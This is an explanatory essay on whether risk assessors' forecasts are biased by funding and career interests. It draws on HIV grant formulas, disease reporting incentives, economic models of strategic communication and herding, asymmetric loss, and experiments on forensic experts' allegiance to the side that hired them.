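# Whether risk assessors' forecasts drift when their funding and careers depend on a hazard

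## What it would mean for a forecast to follow the forecaster's interest

Many people who estimate dangers for a living have budgets or careers that depend on how large those dangers look. HIV counts in the United States are an example. State and local health departments report the number of people in their area with diagnosed HIV to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which passes the counts to the agency that runs the Ryan White program, a federal fund for HIV care. Under the rules in CDC's *HIV and AIDS Data through December 2023* (2025), that agency divides grants according to each area's total cases. A metropolitan area enters the top tier once it has reported more than 2,000 AIDS cases in five years. According to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV Reporting Data and Title I and II Formulas* (2004), such formulas distributed $1.3 billion, or 70% of the fund, in fiscal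 year 2002. So a health department that reports more cases, relative to the rest of the country, brings more money to its state or city.

The health department is a *hazard assessor*, a person or body whose job is to estimate how likely or harmful a danger is. The term covers people who forecast a danger and those who count how often it occurs. Forecasters are harder to audit because the outcome may be decades away.

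*Level bias* is a constant tendency to estimate too high or too low. If a department reports 10% too many cases every year, its trend will still be right, and if every other department overcounts by the same 10%, the shares of grant money need not change. The Institute of Medicine made the same point about undercounting, noting that if all states missed 30% of their cases, the allocations might come out the same. *Drift* is a change in an assessor's estimates over time that the evidence does not explain. A department's estimates have drifted if they were accurate ten years ago and are 10% too high today. Drift can have causes unrelated to money, such as a fashion in modelling.

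A *selection effect* is a difference between groups of assessors that existed before they took the job or the money. An *employment effect* is a change in an assessor's estimates caused by the job or the funding. Someone who says "They only say that because they're paid to" is claiming an employment effect, but the evidence people offer for this claim is often just as consistent with a selection effect.

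### Routes from an interest to a published estimate

An interest can shape published estimates by affecting who takes the job, because few people spend a career on a danger they think negligible. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), describes a similar effect on forecasts of AI's timing rather than its dangers. According to its *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who expect fast progress in AI are likelier to become AI researchers. In the predictions it analysed, the median researcher on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as a person at all kinds of task) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts suspected selection, but acknowledged that expertise could also explain the gap.

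Who leaves a field affects its average forecast as much as who joins. If five assessors put the chance of some disaster at 30% and five put it at 10%, their average is 20%. If three of the sceptics then get bored and quit, the average of the remaining seven is about 24%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Holding the job may also bias the estimates of those who stay, through *motivated reasoning*, which means unintentionally weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one has reason to want. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the psychological experiments and concluded that people cannot simply believe what they like. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and they accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They do not notice that a different goal would have led them to different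 facts. If this is right, the bias should be small where evidence is plentiful and large where a competent person could defend several answers, as is the case for most forecasts of rare disasters.

An old objection to this line of research, which Kunda took seriously, is that people may reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions fit what they already believed, rather than because of any motive. Similarly, a hazard assessor who has long thought a danger grave will read an ambiguous result as confirmation, whether or not they are paid.

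*Strategic reporting* is knowingly stating an estimate that differs from one's belief in order to gain something. An assessor who thinks the chance is 5% but writes 20% in a grant application is doing this. The difference from motivated reasoning matters in practice because an anonymous survey might get a strategic reporter to say 5%, while a motivated reasoner would still say 20% because they believe it.

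An assessor's interest can also affect which questions they choose to answer, even if they answer those questions carefully. A flood office that publishes the damage from the worst storm in a thousand years, but never the damage from an ordinary one, may have calculated both figures correctly. A similar selection can happen without any such interest. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects the predictions will find only early ones.

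Finally, a field's estimates can shift without any single assessor drifting, because funding affects which organisations survive. Imagine a dozen institutes that study the same danger and honestly disagree about it. If donors back the alarmed ones and the calm ones close, after ten years the average published estimate will have risen although no institute has revised its own. Selection can also lower a field's estimates, as when a company closes the in-house office that keeps finding its product dangerous.

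### Splitting a gap between two groups

Suppose that people who work on a hazard put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and that outsiders put it at 5%. The gap is 15 percentage points. Let *x* be the estimate the insiders would give today if they had never taken the job. Then

20 − 5 = (*x* − 5) + (20 − *x*)

where the first bracket is the selection part and the second is the employment part. The equation holds whatever *x* is, which is the problem. These invented figures show four values of *x*, all consistent with the same two averages:

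| Insiders' estimate had they never taken the job | Selection part (points) | Employment part (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15 | 0 |
| 12% | 7 | 8 |
| 5% | 0 | 15 |
| 25% | 20 | −5 |

In the top row, the job didn't change the insiders' forecast. In the third row, it accounts for the whole gap between 20% and 5%. In the bottom row, the job made the insiders less worried than they were when they arrived. We can't tell these cases apart from a survey that reports only 20% and 5%, however many people it covers. We would need some information about *x*, such as what the insiders thought before they took the job.

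Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, had information of that kind on a different question, whether studying economics makes people selfish. Every semester the University of Zurich asked its students whether they wanted to give a few francs to two funds for other students. Over five semesters and 96,783 decisions, economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time and other students 68.7% of the time. The popular explanation, that economics teaching makes students less generous, was wrong, at least in Zurich. Economics students were already less generous in their first decision, which they made before their first lecture. When Frey and Meier followed the same individuals through their studies, they found no sign that economics teaching reduced giving. The shortfall came almost entirely from students who went on to choose business economics. They gave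 in 61% of their early decisions, against 73% for those who later chose political economics.

Hazard assessors also learn from their jobs. Someone who joins a volcano observatory and raises their estimate of an eruption from 12% to 20% may have done so because of the seismograph data. That would be an employment effect by the definition above, but a justified one. The selection part is just as ambiguous, since people may enter a field because they already know something that outsiders do not. Neither part of the gap is an error in itself. If the true chance is 20%, the outsiders' estimate is too low by the full 15 points.

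### When the hazard itself is growing

Comparing the same assessors over time avoids some of these problems but introduces another, because a growing hazard can raise both funding and forecasts. Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year in some region, and ten years later it kills 200. The legislature doubles the budget of the office that tracks the disease, and the office doubles its forecast. Funding and forecast have risen together without any bias. Any claim that funding inflates estimates has to account first for changes in the hazard, which a chart of budgets against warnings does not do.

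Funding can also raise an honest count, because it pays for finding cases. The Institute of Medicine found that state HIV surveillance programs depended largely on federal money, and that a new reporting system took between 18 months and several years to become reasonably complete. States that had reported HIV for a long time had many more HIV cases relative to their AIDS cases than states that had just begun. An observer who saw only that funding and the count had both risen might suspect padding, when the office was recording existing patients whom nobody had reported before. Telling the two apart requires an event that changes the assessors' incentives but not the hazard. Most of the statistical designs for testing AI forecasters rely on this idea.

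### Why the direction is not obvious

The usual accusation is that assessors exaggerate, since a bigger danger means a bigger budget. Sometimes they would gain more from a small one.

African governments have had reasons both to hide meningitis outbreaks and to report them. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require vaccination of pilgrims, and reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. A government that reported meningitis therefore risked trouble for its pilgrims. After another large outbreak in 1996, the World Health Organization began giving subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, so reporting now brought help. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tracked which of 54 African countries reported any cases. Relative to the earlier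 trend, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting each year under the Saudi rules, and about 6% more reported each year once the vaccine was on offer.

To check whether the disease itself had changed, Laxminarayan and colleagues looked at the same countries' measles reports, since neither policy covered measles, and found no comparable turns. Measured against measles, the later rise remains, but the fall under the Saudi rules shrinks to about 3% a year and is only marginally significant. The fall was also concentrated in countries with few past cases. If vaccination had reduced outbreaks, the worst-hit countries should have stopped reporting as well. More likely, countries with a small problem could plausibly claim to have none, while countries with a well-known one could not. The study is observational, and WHO standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine scheme began,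 so Laxminarayan and colleagues don't claim proof. Still, it is decent evidence that the same kind of assessor will lean either way, depending on whether a report brings harm or benefit.

Vaccination records show the incentive to look successful. The vaccine alliance GAVI paid governments according to how many more children they reported as immunised. A commentary from the Center for Global Development cites one study's estimate that about 6.2 million of the reported children may not have been vaccinated, and that GAVI may have paid $140 million more than household surveys would have justified. The commentary also describes it as well known that surveys show lower vaccination figures than official records, so the payments may not explain the whole discrepancy.

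A danger that is almost beaten may be the best kind for fundraising, because it is serious enough to need money and close enough to the end that the money seems well spent. The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 with a target date of 2000. Its own monitoring board later criticised an "almost there" story that was "close to magical thinking", as quoted in the Daily Excelsior's *Global polio eradication effort struggles with the end game*. The Independent Monitoring Board's *The Glass Mountain* (2025) describes that story as still upbeat in late 2023. The board had judged in 2023, largely from the campaign's own data, that failure was very likely. The campaign missed its goals for that year, cases surged in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2024, and the deadline is now 2029. This does not prove that fundraising produced the optimism, since people who have given decades to a cause may be hopeful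 without a financial motive.

It is too easy to accuse assessors of self-interest if the accuser doesn't have to say which way that interest would push their estimates. If critics take a high estimate as proof that the assessor wants funding, and a low one as proof that the assessor wants to please industry, no estimate can count against their theory. This can easily happen with AI risk, because safety researchers may gain if the risk looks large and AI companies may gain if it looks small. Anyone who makes the accusation should have to state the expected direction before looking at the estimates.

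### What an incentive shows

Medicine has considered this problem for longer than most fields. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional judgment, whether or not anybody has given in to it. Professional advancement and recognition can create a conflict as well as money, but rules concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure. The National Academies also explain that such rules don't address motives because outsiders can seldom establish them. Many readers can't judge a researcher's results, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done, so they can't simply follow an accused researcher's request to judge the results and ignore the funding. This difficulty is extreme for forecasts of rare catastrophes.

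An incentive is a reason to check a forecast, but it is not evidence that the forecast is false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a hazard is serious. A disinterested assessor would issue a warning 90% of the time if it is serious and 10% of the time if it is not, so a warning should raise your estimate to 50%. Now suppose the assessor has a stake in alarm and issues warnings 90% of the time if the hazard is serious and, say, 45% of the time if it is not. A warning should then raise your estimate only to about 18%. In the worst case, the assessor warns you no matter what, and you should ignore the warning and stay at 10%, but you still have no reason to go lower.

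A check can begin with how much money depends on the estimate. Congress weakened the incentive to overcount in the HIV formulas by guaranteeing each area a percentage of its previous grant. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 2005 that San Francisco's allocation still reflected patients who had died. The city reported only 614 new AIDS cases from 2019 to 2023, far below the 2,000 threshold, but it stays in the top tier because an area drops out only if it fails two separate tests three years in a row. San Francisco easily passes the other test, with 9,908 residents living with HIV that has at some point reached the AIDS stage. An established area like this would lose less money from a somewhat lower count than one would expect from the formula.

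Researchers have often checked the case counts in AIDS registries against hospital records and death certificates, and the Institute of Medicine collected the results. Most registries had caught the great majority of cases. The errors in these comparisons were omissions, and in one South Carolina study from the 1980s the registry held only about 60% of the cases it should have. A financial incentive to inflate the counts should have produced extra cases instead. But these results are weaker evidence against inflation than they seem, because most of the studies were designed to find missing cases and would not have detected invented ones.

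## What theories of incentives predict

Economists have several models of people who are paid for information that the payer can't easily check, and the models differ on which way the estimates will be biased. Some predict exaggeration and one predicts vagueness. Others predict that forecasts will cluster together or spread apart, but won't be too high or too low on average.

### Agencies that want bigger budgets

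The charge that agencies exaggerate owes much to the economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he assumed that officials try to maximise their agency's total budget because their salary, power, reputation and ability to make changes in the public interest all grow with it. He also assumed that an agency offers the legislature a set amount of output for a set budget, to accept or reject as a whole, rather than selling its services one at a time.

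Niskanen gave a numerical example with an unnamed product, here called inspections. The first inspection is worth 200 to the legislature, and each further one is worth 1 less. A competitive industry would carry out 100 inspections for a total of 10,000. Niskanen's agency carries out about 167 and spends 19,444. By that point, one more inspection costs 158 and is worth 33. The legislature accepts anyway because the early inspections are worth far more than they cost, so the package as a whole just breaks even. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes how the agency deceives the legislature. The agency finds the largest output that the legislature would barely accept, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

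In Niskanen's model, the agency lies about costs, but the legislature knows what the output is worth. A hazard estimate instead changes what the legislature thinks protection is worth. Niskanen expected agencies to try to influence this too, through promotion that cites public "need" or military "requirement". His example can be extended to show how much they might gain. Suppose the agency exaggerates the hazard until the legislature values the first inspection at 220 instead of 200, an increase of 10%, and still values each further inspection at 1 less than the one before. The largest budget the legislature will accept then rises by 23%, to about 23,844.

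This predicts an upward bias in the level of forecasts but not drift, because Niskanen's model leaves out time. A Cato Institute chapter on why American leaders exaggerate foreign threats includes it. If a defence programme benefits a few organisations a lot and costs each taxpayer a little, hardly anyone outside those organisations has a reason to check their estimates. The organisations also outlast the threat, and they may exaggerate it more as it fades, because that is when their budgets are in danger. Some find a new purpose instead, which is called *goal succession*. Organisations can exaggerate without lying, much as someone in the chapter's example warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. But the chapter also explains that exaggeration might fail when organisations compete for money. If the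 army overstates an enemy's strength to get more soldiers, the air force may correct the record to protect its own budget.

The main objection to Niskanen is that officials don't seem to want the larger budgets he assumed they want. The political scientist Julie Dolan compared the spending preferences of senior federal executives with those of the public, and Government Executive (2002) reported the results. Career officials at the health department wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which their department handled. They thought public schools, which the department did not handle, were more deserving of an increase. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show what these officials ask for at budget time.

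Niskanen's theory predicts that when the unit cost of a public service falls, total spending on it rises, because the agency expands the service by more than enough to use up the savings. Another test, *Budget maximizing governmental agencies* (1981), compared this and a related prediction about public employment with existing research on government activity and found support for neither. The theory nevertheless became, in the words of Miller and Moe, "the cornerstone of a scientific movement of sorts" for privatisation and competition. Neither test involved a forecast, so an agency could still exaggerate a hazard for some other reason. But the assumption that an agency wants a bigger budget needs evidence in each case.

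### Experts whose interests are known

In Niskanen's model, the legislature is easy to fool. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) instead models a recipient who knows about the expert's interest and allows for it.

Suppose that a flood engineer knows how severe the next flood will be, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the mayor knows only that every value is equally likely. The mayor wants to build defences that match the flood's severity, but the engineer wants them 10 points higher. If the mayor took the engineer's figures literally, an engineer who knew the flood would be a 40 would say 50. A mayor who realised this would subtract 10, so the engineer would say 60, and so on, which means the mayor can't rely on any exact figure the engineer gives.

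The engineer can still convey some information with two vague words. Suppose the engineer reports "low" for floods below 30 and "high" for floods above it. The mayor builds for the average flood each word covers, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An engineer who expects a flood of 20 and wants defences of 30 honestly says "low", because that leaves the defences 15 points short, while "high" would put them 35 points over. The cutoff has to be 30 because an engineer who expects exactly 30 wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either word.

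With a disagreement of 10 points, the engineer can credibly use at most two categories. If the engineer wanted only 1 extra point, the limit would be seven. At 25 points or more, the mayor learns nothing from the engineer's reports. Crawford and Sobel proved the general version, in which the expert reports only which interval the truth lies in.

The mayor is not misled on average, because the defences average 50, the same as the floods. But the engineer's interest removes detail from the forecasts. This hurts the engineer too, who would often have done better by committing to honest numbers, had that been possible. If a hazard agency and its readers are in this situation, we should expect the agency to use broad categories such as "elevated risk" and its readers to discount precise figures.

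The theory depends on the mayor knowing which way the engineer is biased and by how much. A newspaper reader seeing a risk estimate for the first time often knows neither, so exaggeration can work. Lying also carries no direct penalty in this model, as in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture's example of a firm that asks job applicants whether they would be good employees. Hazard assessors, however, usually have to show some data. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older family of models, which it describes as allowing experts to withhold information but not to lie. A flood engineer who has to publish river-gauge readings is closer to that case, so the thing to check is which readings are missing.

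### Forecasters who protect their reputation

Even an assessor with no stake in the hazard benefits from looking competent. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models two managers, each either smart or dumb, who decide one after the other whether to invest. Smart managers tend to receive the same information about the truth, while dumb ones receive unrelated noise, so disagreement makes an employer less inclined to think that both are smart. If they agree and are both wrong, the cause may have been bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sums up the motive for agreeing as "share the blame". The second manager therefore copies the first, even when their own information points the other way.

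If expert panels behave like this, ten panels that agree about a hazard may together have little more information than the first panel had. Their shared estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which panel happened to go first.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed that a forecaster can have a reason to move a forecast toward the consensus even before anyone else has published one. Suppose the public expects an epidemic to kill 20 people, and a forecaster's private estimate is 60. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 40. An audience that assumes honesty will infer from this that the private estimate was 60. If 40 people die, as the forecaster expects, that estimate will look 20 too high. A forecast of 30 would instead lead the audience to infer a private estimate of 40, so the forecaster can look better informed by publishing 30, even though 40 is their best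 forecast.

This trick only works on an audience that doesn't expect it. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) explains that when the audience does expect it, a forecaster who cares only about reputation can credibly convey whether their information lies above or below the consensus, but not how far away it is. This resembles the engineer's "low" and "high", even though this forecaster doesn't care what anybody does about the epidemic.

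Marinovic and colleagues collected evidence on stock analysts that fits parts of this story. Analysts with less experience, who still have a reputation to make, stay closer to the consensus. Analysts also herd more when they forecast further ahead, which is a bad sign for forecasts of hazards whose outcomes are decades away. However, several studies found the opposite of herding, and forecasters can have a good reason to do this.

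### Forecasters who gain by standing out

A forecaster gains more from being right when everyone else is wrong. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose employers value both accuracy and publicity, with the publicity shared among those who are exactly right. For example, 100 forecasters might all believe that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. If they all forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity, while anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. If only publicity matters, they keep switching until 50 forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%, so they appear to disagree even though their beliefs are identical.

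As long as the possible outcomes are symmetric, the average forecast stays unbiased, because when many forecasters guess high, guessing low becomes more attractive. Forecasters whose employers care more about accuracy will stay closer to the middle.

Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American growth from 1976 to 1995. Forecasters at industrial corporations, who mostly advise their own managers, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in the size of these differences, but less than 1% once their direction was counted as well. Knowing the employer therefore helped predict how unusual a forecast would be, but was almost no help in predicting whether it would be high or low.

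Employers can affect the direction of a forecast. Laster and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which of the firms in their study would gain more from strong growth. They cite a study by Takatoshi Ito in which the interests were clearer, since importers and exporters want the exchange rate to move in opposite directions. Ito found that forecasters leaned towards the rates that would help their employers.

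Marinovic and colleagues used 1,318 growth forecasts from *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004 to estimate whether conformity or publicity influences forecasters more. The forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, while honest forecasters would have given it about 0.13, so they exaggerated what was distinctive in their own information. Gemmi and Valchev (2021), in *Public Information and Survey Expectations*, also found that forecasters react too strongly to private information and too weakly to public information. They consider this pattern consistent with forecasters deliberately differentiating themselves.

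Overconfidence alone could also produce both findings, as Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Two further results make it less convincing that forecasters are trying to stand out. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasts overreact in a similar way among people who don't call themselves professionals, who presumably have few clients to impress. Marinovic and colleagues also found that forecasts were even more scattered in an anonymous survey than in the public one. Anonymity should have removed the reward for standing out, but it may not have changed anything, because people in the industry say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the numbers they had already prepared for publication.

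Laster and colleagues also mention the "Rolodex hypothesis", that journalists who want a range of views keep the phone numbers of a consistent optimist and a consistent pessimist, and call them whether or not they have been right. Such a forecaster has to stay on the same side year after year. In Laster and colleagues' own model, forecasters compete for publicity and have to be right at least occasionally. The Rolodex hypothesis may suit hazards better, because a forecaster of rare catastrophes may never get the chance to be right.

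In these models, forecasts are biased in a consistent direction only if someone rewards that bias. When Marinovic and colleagues added a reward for optimism to their model, the average forecast became too optimistic. The bias was larger when the reward was larger and smaller when public information was better. There is some evidence of such rewards in finance, where analysts with a record of optimism have had better careers than equally accurate but less optimistic colleagues.

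### When one kind of error costs more

An assessor can also publish a high figure for a good reason. Suppose a health agency has to tell a hospital how many beds an outbreak will fill. Each bed too few causes a loss of *c*<sub>u</sub>, because a patient goes without, and each bed too many causes a loss of *c*<sub>o</sub>, because it stands empty. The agency is unsure of the true number, and *F*(*r*) is the probability it gives to that number being no more than *r*. It must decide which *r* to report.

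Consider adding one more bed to the report. If the true number is higher than *r*, which has probability 1 − *F*(*r*), the extra bed saves *c*<sub>u</sub>. If it isn't, which has probability *F*(*r*), the extra bed wastes *c*<sub>o</sub>. It is worth adding beds until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

*c*<sub>u</sub> × (1 − *F*(*r*)) = *c*<sub>o</sub> × *F*(*r*)

*F*(*r*) = *c*<sub>u</sub> / (*c*<sub>u</sub> + *c*<sub>o</sub>)

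So the best report is the *c*<sub>u</sub>/(*c*<sub>u</sub> + *c*<sub>o</sub>) quantile of the agency's belief, the number it thinks has that probability of being at least as high as the truth. If the two errors are equally bad, this is the median. If a missing bed is nine times as bad as an empty one, it is the 90th percentile.

For many hazards these numbers are very different. Suppose the agency's belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of beds follows a bell curve, with a median of 100 beds and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. The 90th percentile of the curve is 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the agency should report 100 × *e*<sup>1.28</sup>, or about 360 beds. It can report 360 honestly even though it thinks the number is as likely to be below 100 as above. If an empty bed were nine times as bad as a missing one, the same belief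 would lead the agency to report about 28.

Someone who later audits this agency will find that about nine in ten of its *signed errors* (forecast minus outcome) are positive, which looks just like the record of an agency that exaggerates for money. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found the same weakness in the standard tests of whether forecasters are rational. If a rational forecaster minds one kind of error even slightly more than the other, those tests are poor at distinguishing that forecaster from an irrational one.

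The margin depends on how uncertain the agency is. If better data cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 and the median stayed at 100, the best report would fall from 360 to about 190. This fall wouldn't be drift as defined earlier, because the new data explain it, though outsiders who saw the estimate nearly halve might accuse the agency of having exaggerated the hazard.

Any run of overestimates can be defended by assuming that underestimates do more harm, by a large enough ratio. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method of Elliott and colleagues to forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and by private economists. They found that the implied difference in harm between overestimates and underestimates changed over time in both size and direction. The forecasters' priorities may have changed, or the method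 may have been fitting a ratio to errors that had some other cause.

The right figure to report also depends on who is harmed by an error. If a missing bed is three times as bad as an empty one for patients and taxpayers, the agency should report the 75th percentile, or about 196 beds. If the agency's director would be sacked for a shortage but only mildly criticised for a surplus, the director's ratio might be 9 to 1, and the report would be 360. Of the 260 beds above the median, 96 protect patients and 164 protect the director. An agency can avoid this problem by publishing its whole distribution, which lets readers weigh shortages against surpluses for themselves. If it publishes a single figure, it should at least say which quantile it is, because a "possible" number and a "probable" one call for different plans. A hospital that mistakes 360 for the agency's best guess may add its own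 safety margin.

### How soon the outcome is known

A weather forecaster who says 30% whenever the true chance of rain is 15% will be caught quickly, because after a hundred such days it will have rained on about 15, and anyone who has kept count can see that the forecasts were too high.

Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 0.1% a year and an assessor says 1%. The probability of thirty years without a catastrophe is 97% at the true rate and 74% at the assessor's. An observer who initially considered the two figures equally likely should be only 57% confident in the lower one after thirty such years. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 325 years without a catastrophe. The assessor has overstated the danger tenfold, but their record over a whole career provides very little evidence of the error. The same is true of an assessor who understates a danger tenfold, unless the catastrophe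 happens.

Any reward for a convenient forecast of a distant hazard comes now, while the penalty for a wrong one comes late or never. This lack of feedback removes a restraint on other incentives to bias estimates, whether upward or downward. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who care only about reputation and whose forecasts nobody can ever check repeat what everyone already believed. A forecaster whose living depends on calls from journalists would keep making the same extreme forecast, and an agency that wants a larger budget could safely exaggerate. Assessors can restore some accountability by also forecasting things that will happen soon, such as next year's case count, though people can be good at these forecasts and bad at long-range ones.

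Quick feedback doesn't fully prevent bias. Official figures settle growth forecasts within about a year, yet a study by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), found that politics affects them. When a Republican is president, Republican-affiliated forecasters predict 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth, relative to Democratic-affiliated ones, and their forecasts are less accurate. They showed no such bias about inflation or unemployment. Nobody appears to have paid them to be optimistic. Risk assessors with equally strong loyalties would probably be at least as biased on questions that won't be settled in their lifetime.

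Scoring can also create bad incentives. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined websites that score public predictions. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), where lower is better. A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, because even stating that exact probability would be expected to worsen their average. Where only the top few places win money, forecasters have a reason to distort their probabilities for a better chance at a prize. Media attention has a different flaw. Laster and colleagues observe that business journalists celebrate the year's best forecaster and have good reasons not to embarrass the worst.

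### Predictions to compare with the evidence

| Theory | Sign of the error | Size | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget-maximising agency (Niskanen) | Too high | Larger where the budget responds strongly to the estimate | None; the model is static |
| Interests that outlast a threat (Cato Institute) | Too high | Larger where few outsiders can check, smaller where agencies compete | Grows as the danger fades |
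| Biased expert, wary reader (Crawford and Sobel) | None on average, but detail is lost | Vaguer as interests diverge; no information at all if they diverge enough | None unless interests change |
| Protecting a reputation (Scharfstein and Stein; Ottaviani and Sørensen) | Towards the consensus, whether that is high or low | Larger for inexperienced forecasters and distant outcomes | Estimates lag behind private evidence |
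| Standing out (Laster and colleagues) | Away from the consensus on both sides; the average is about right | Larger where the employer needs publicity | Scatter grows if publicity becomes more valuable |
| Reliable extremist (the Rolodex hypothesis) | Always the same for a given forecaster | Large enough to be newsworthy | Little, whatever the evidence |
| Unequal costs of error | Towards the cheaper mistake | 3.6 times the median in the hospital example | Shrinks as uncertainty falls |

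## Experiments that changed who hired or paid the assessor

Experimenters can separate an employment effect from a selection effect by assigning assessors to clients at random. The assessors working for each client should then be alike on average before they start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the job. Most researchers who have tried this with trained assessors studied expert witnesses in criminal cases.

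### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Twenty American states can confine sex offenders in mental hospitals after their prison terms if the offenders seem likely to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess the same person. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes an earlier study of 23 such trials in Texas, in which the prosecution's experts gave higher scores for psychopathy than the defence's experts. This looks like *adversarial allegiance*, the tendency of expert witnesses to reach findings that favour the side that hired them, but lawyers shop around for experts, so the two sides may have hired people who already disagreed.

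Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether the hiring side sways forensic experts by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers had offered free training in two common scales for assessing offenders, in exchange for some paid consulting a few weeks later. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people took the training and all but ten came back. Each expert spent 15 minutes with a retired lawyer working for the researchers. He told half of them that he was with the prosecution and the other half that he was with the defence. The experts then scored, for about $400, what they thought was part of a large batch of cases, but they all had the same four files.

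RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013) quotes some of the lawyer's script. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk. In both roles he hinted at more work later. Four experts saw through the deception, and the researchers discarded their data.

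One of the scales, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), runs from 0 to 40 and requires the expert to judge traits such as whether somebody is glib or superficially charming. On the three main cases, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher than those who thought they worked for the defence. The other scale, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. The prosecution experts gave higher scores on this scale too, but the gap was smaller, and RSOL Wisconsin reports that it was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

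Researchers often express such gaps as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. This allows comparisons between scales with different units. Short gives values of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The figure would be 54% for a *d* of 0.14 and 50% if allegiance had no effect.

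PCL-R scores probably shifted more because the instrument leaves more to judgment. Competent experts can read the same interview and disagree about whether the offender is glib, but they should agree about how many convictions he has. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict this difference.

Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that the prosecution expert scored more than six points above the defence expert in 29% of all possible pairings, when normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A gap of this size can matter in court, where a score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger. However, the comparison with 3% overstates the effect of hiring, because the experts also disagreed a lot with colleagues on their own side. In one case the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35. If the standard deviation on each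 side was 4.5 points, which is about what a three-point average gap and a *d* in the middle of the reported range imply, the prosecution expert would score more than six points higher in about 32% of pairings, close to the 29% observed. But this would also happen in about 17% of pairings if the client had no effect, so the client accounts for perhaps half of these large gaps. UVA Health's press release, *Bias in the courtroom*, went further than Boccaccini and claimed that most opposing pairs differed by more than chance could explain.

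Many experts may not have shifted their scores at all. Daniel Murrie, the lead researcher, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed biased scoring, and the two sides' scores overlapped a great deal. The researchers couldn't identify the unbiased experts because each worked for only one side, so nobody knows how they would have scored the files for the other. The researchers looked for characteristics that predicted bias, such as experience, speciality and attitudes toward sex offenders, and found none. They also ruled out that a few grossly biased experts had produced the whole effect.

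In follow-up surveys, the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but according to the project report on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, they mostly thought it affected people unlike themselves. Public employees blamed private practitioners, and older clinicians blamed younger ones.

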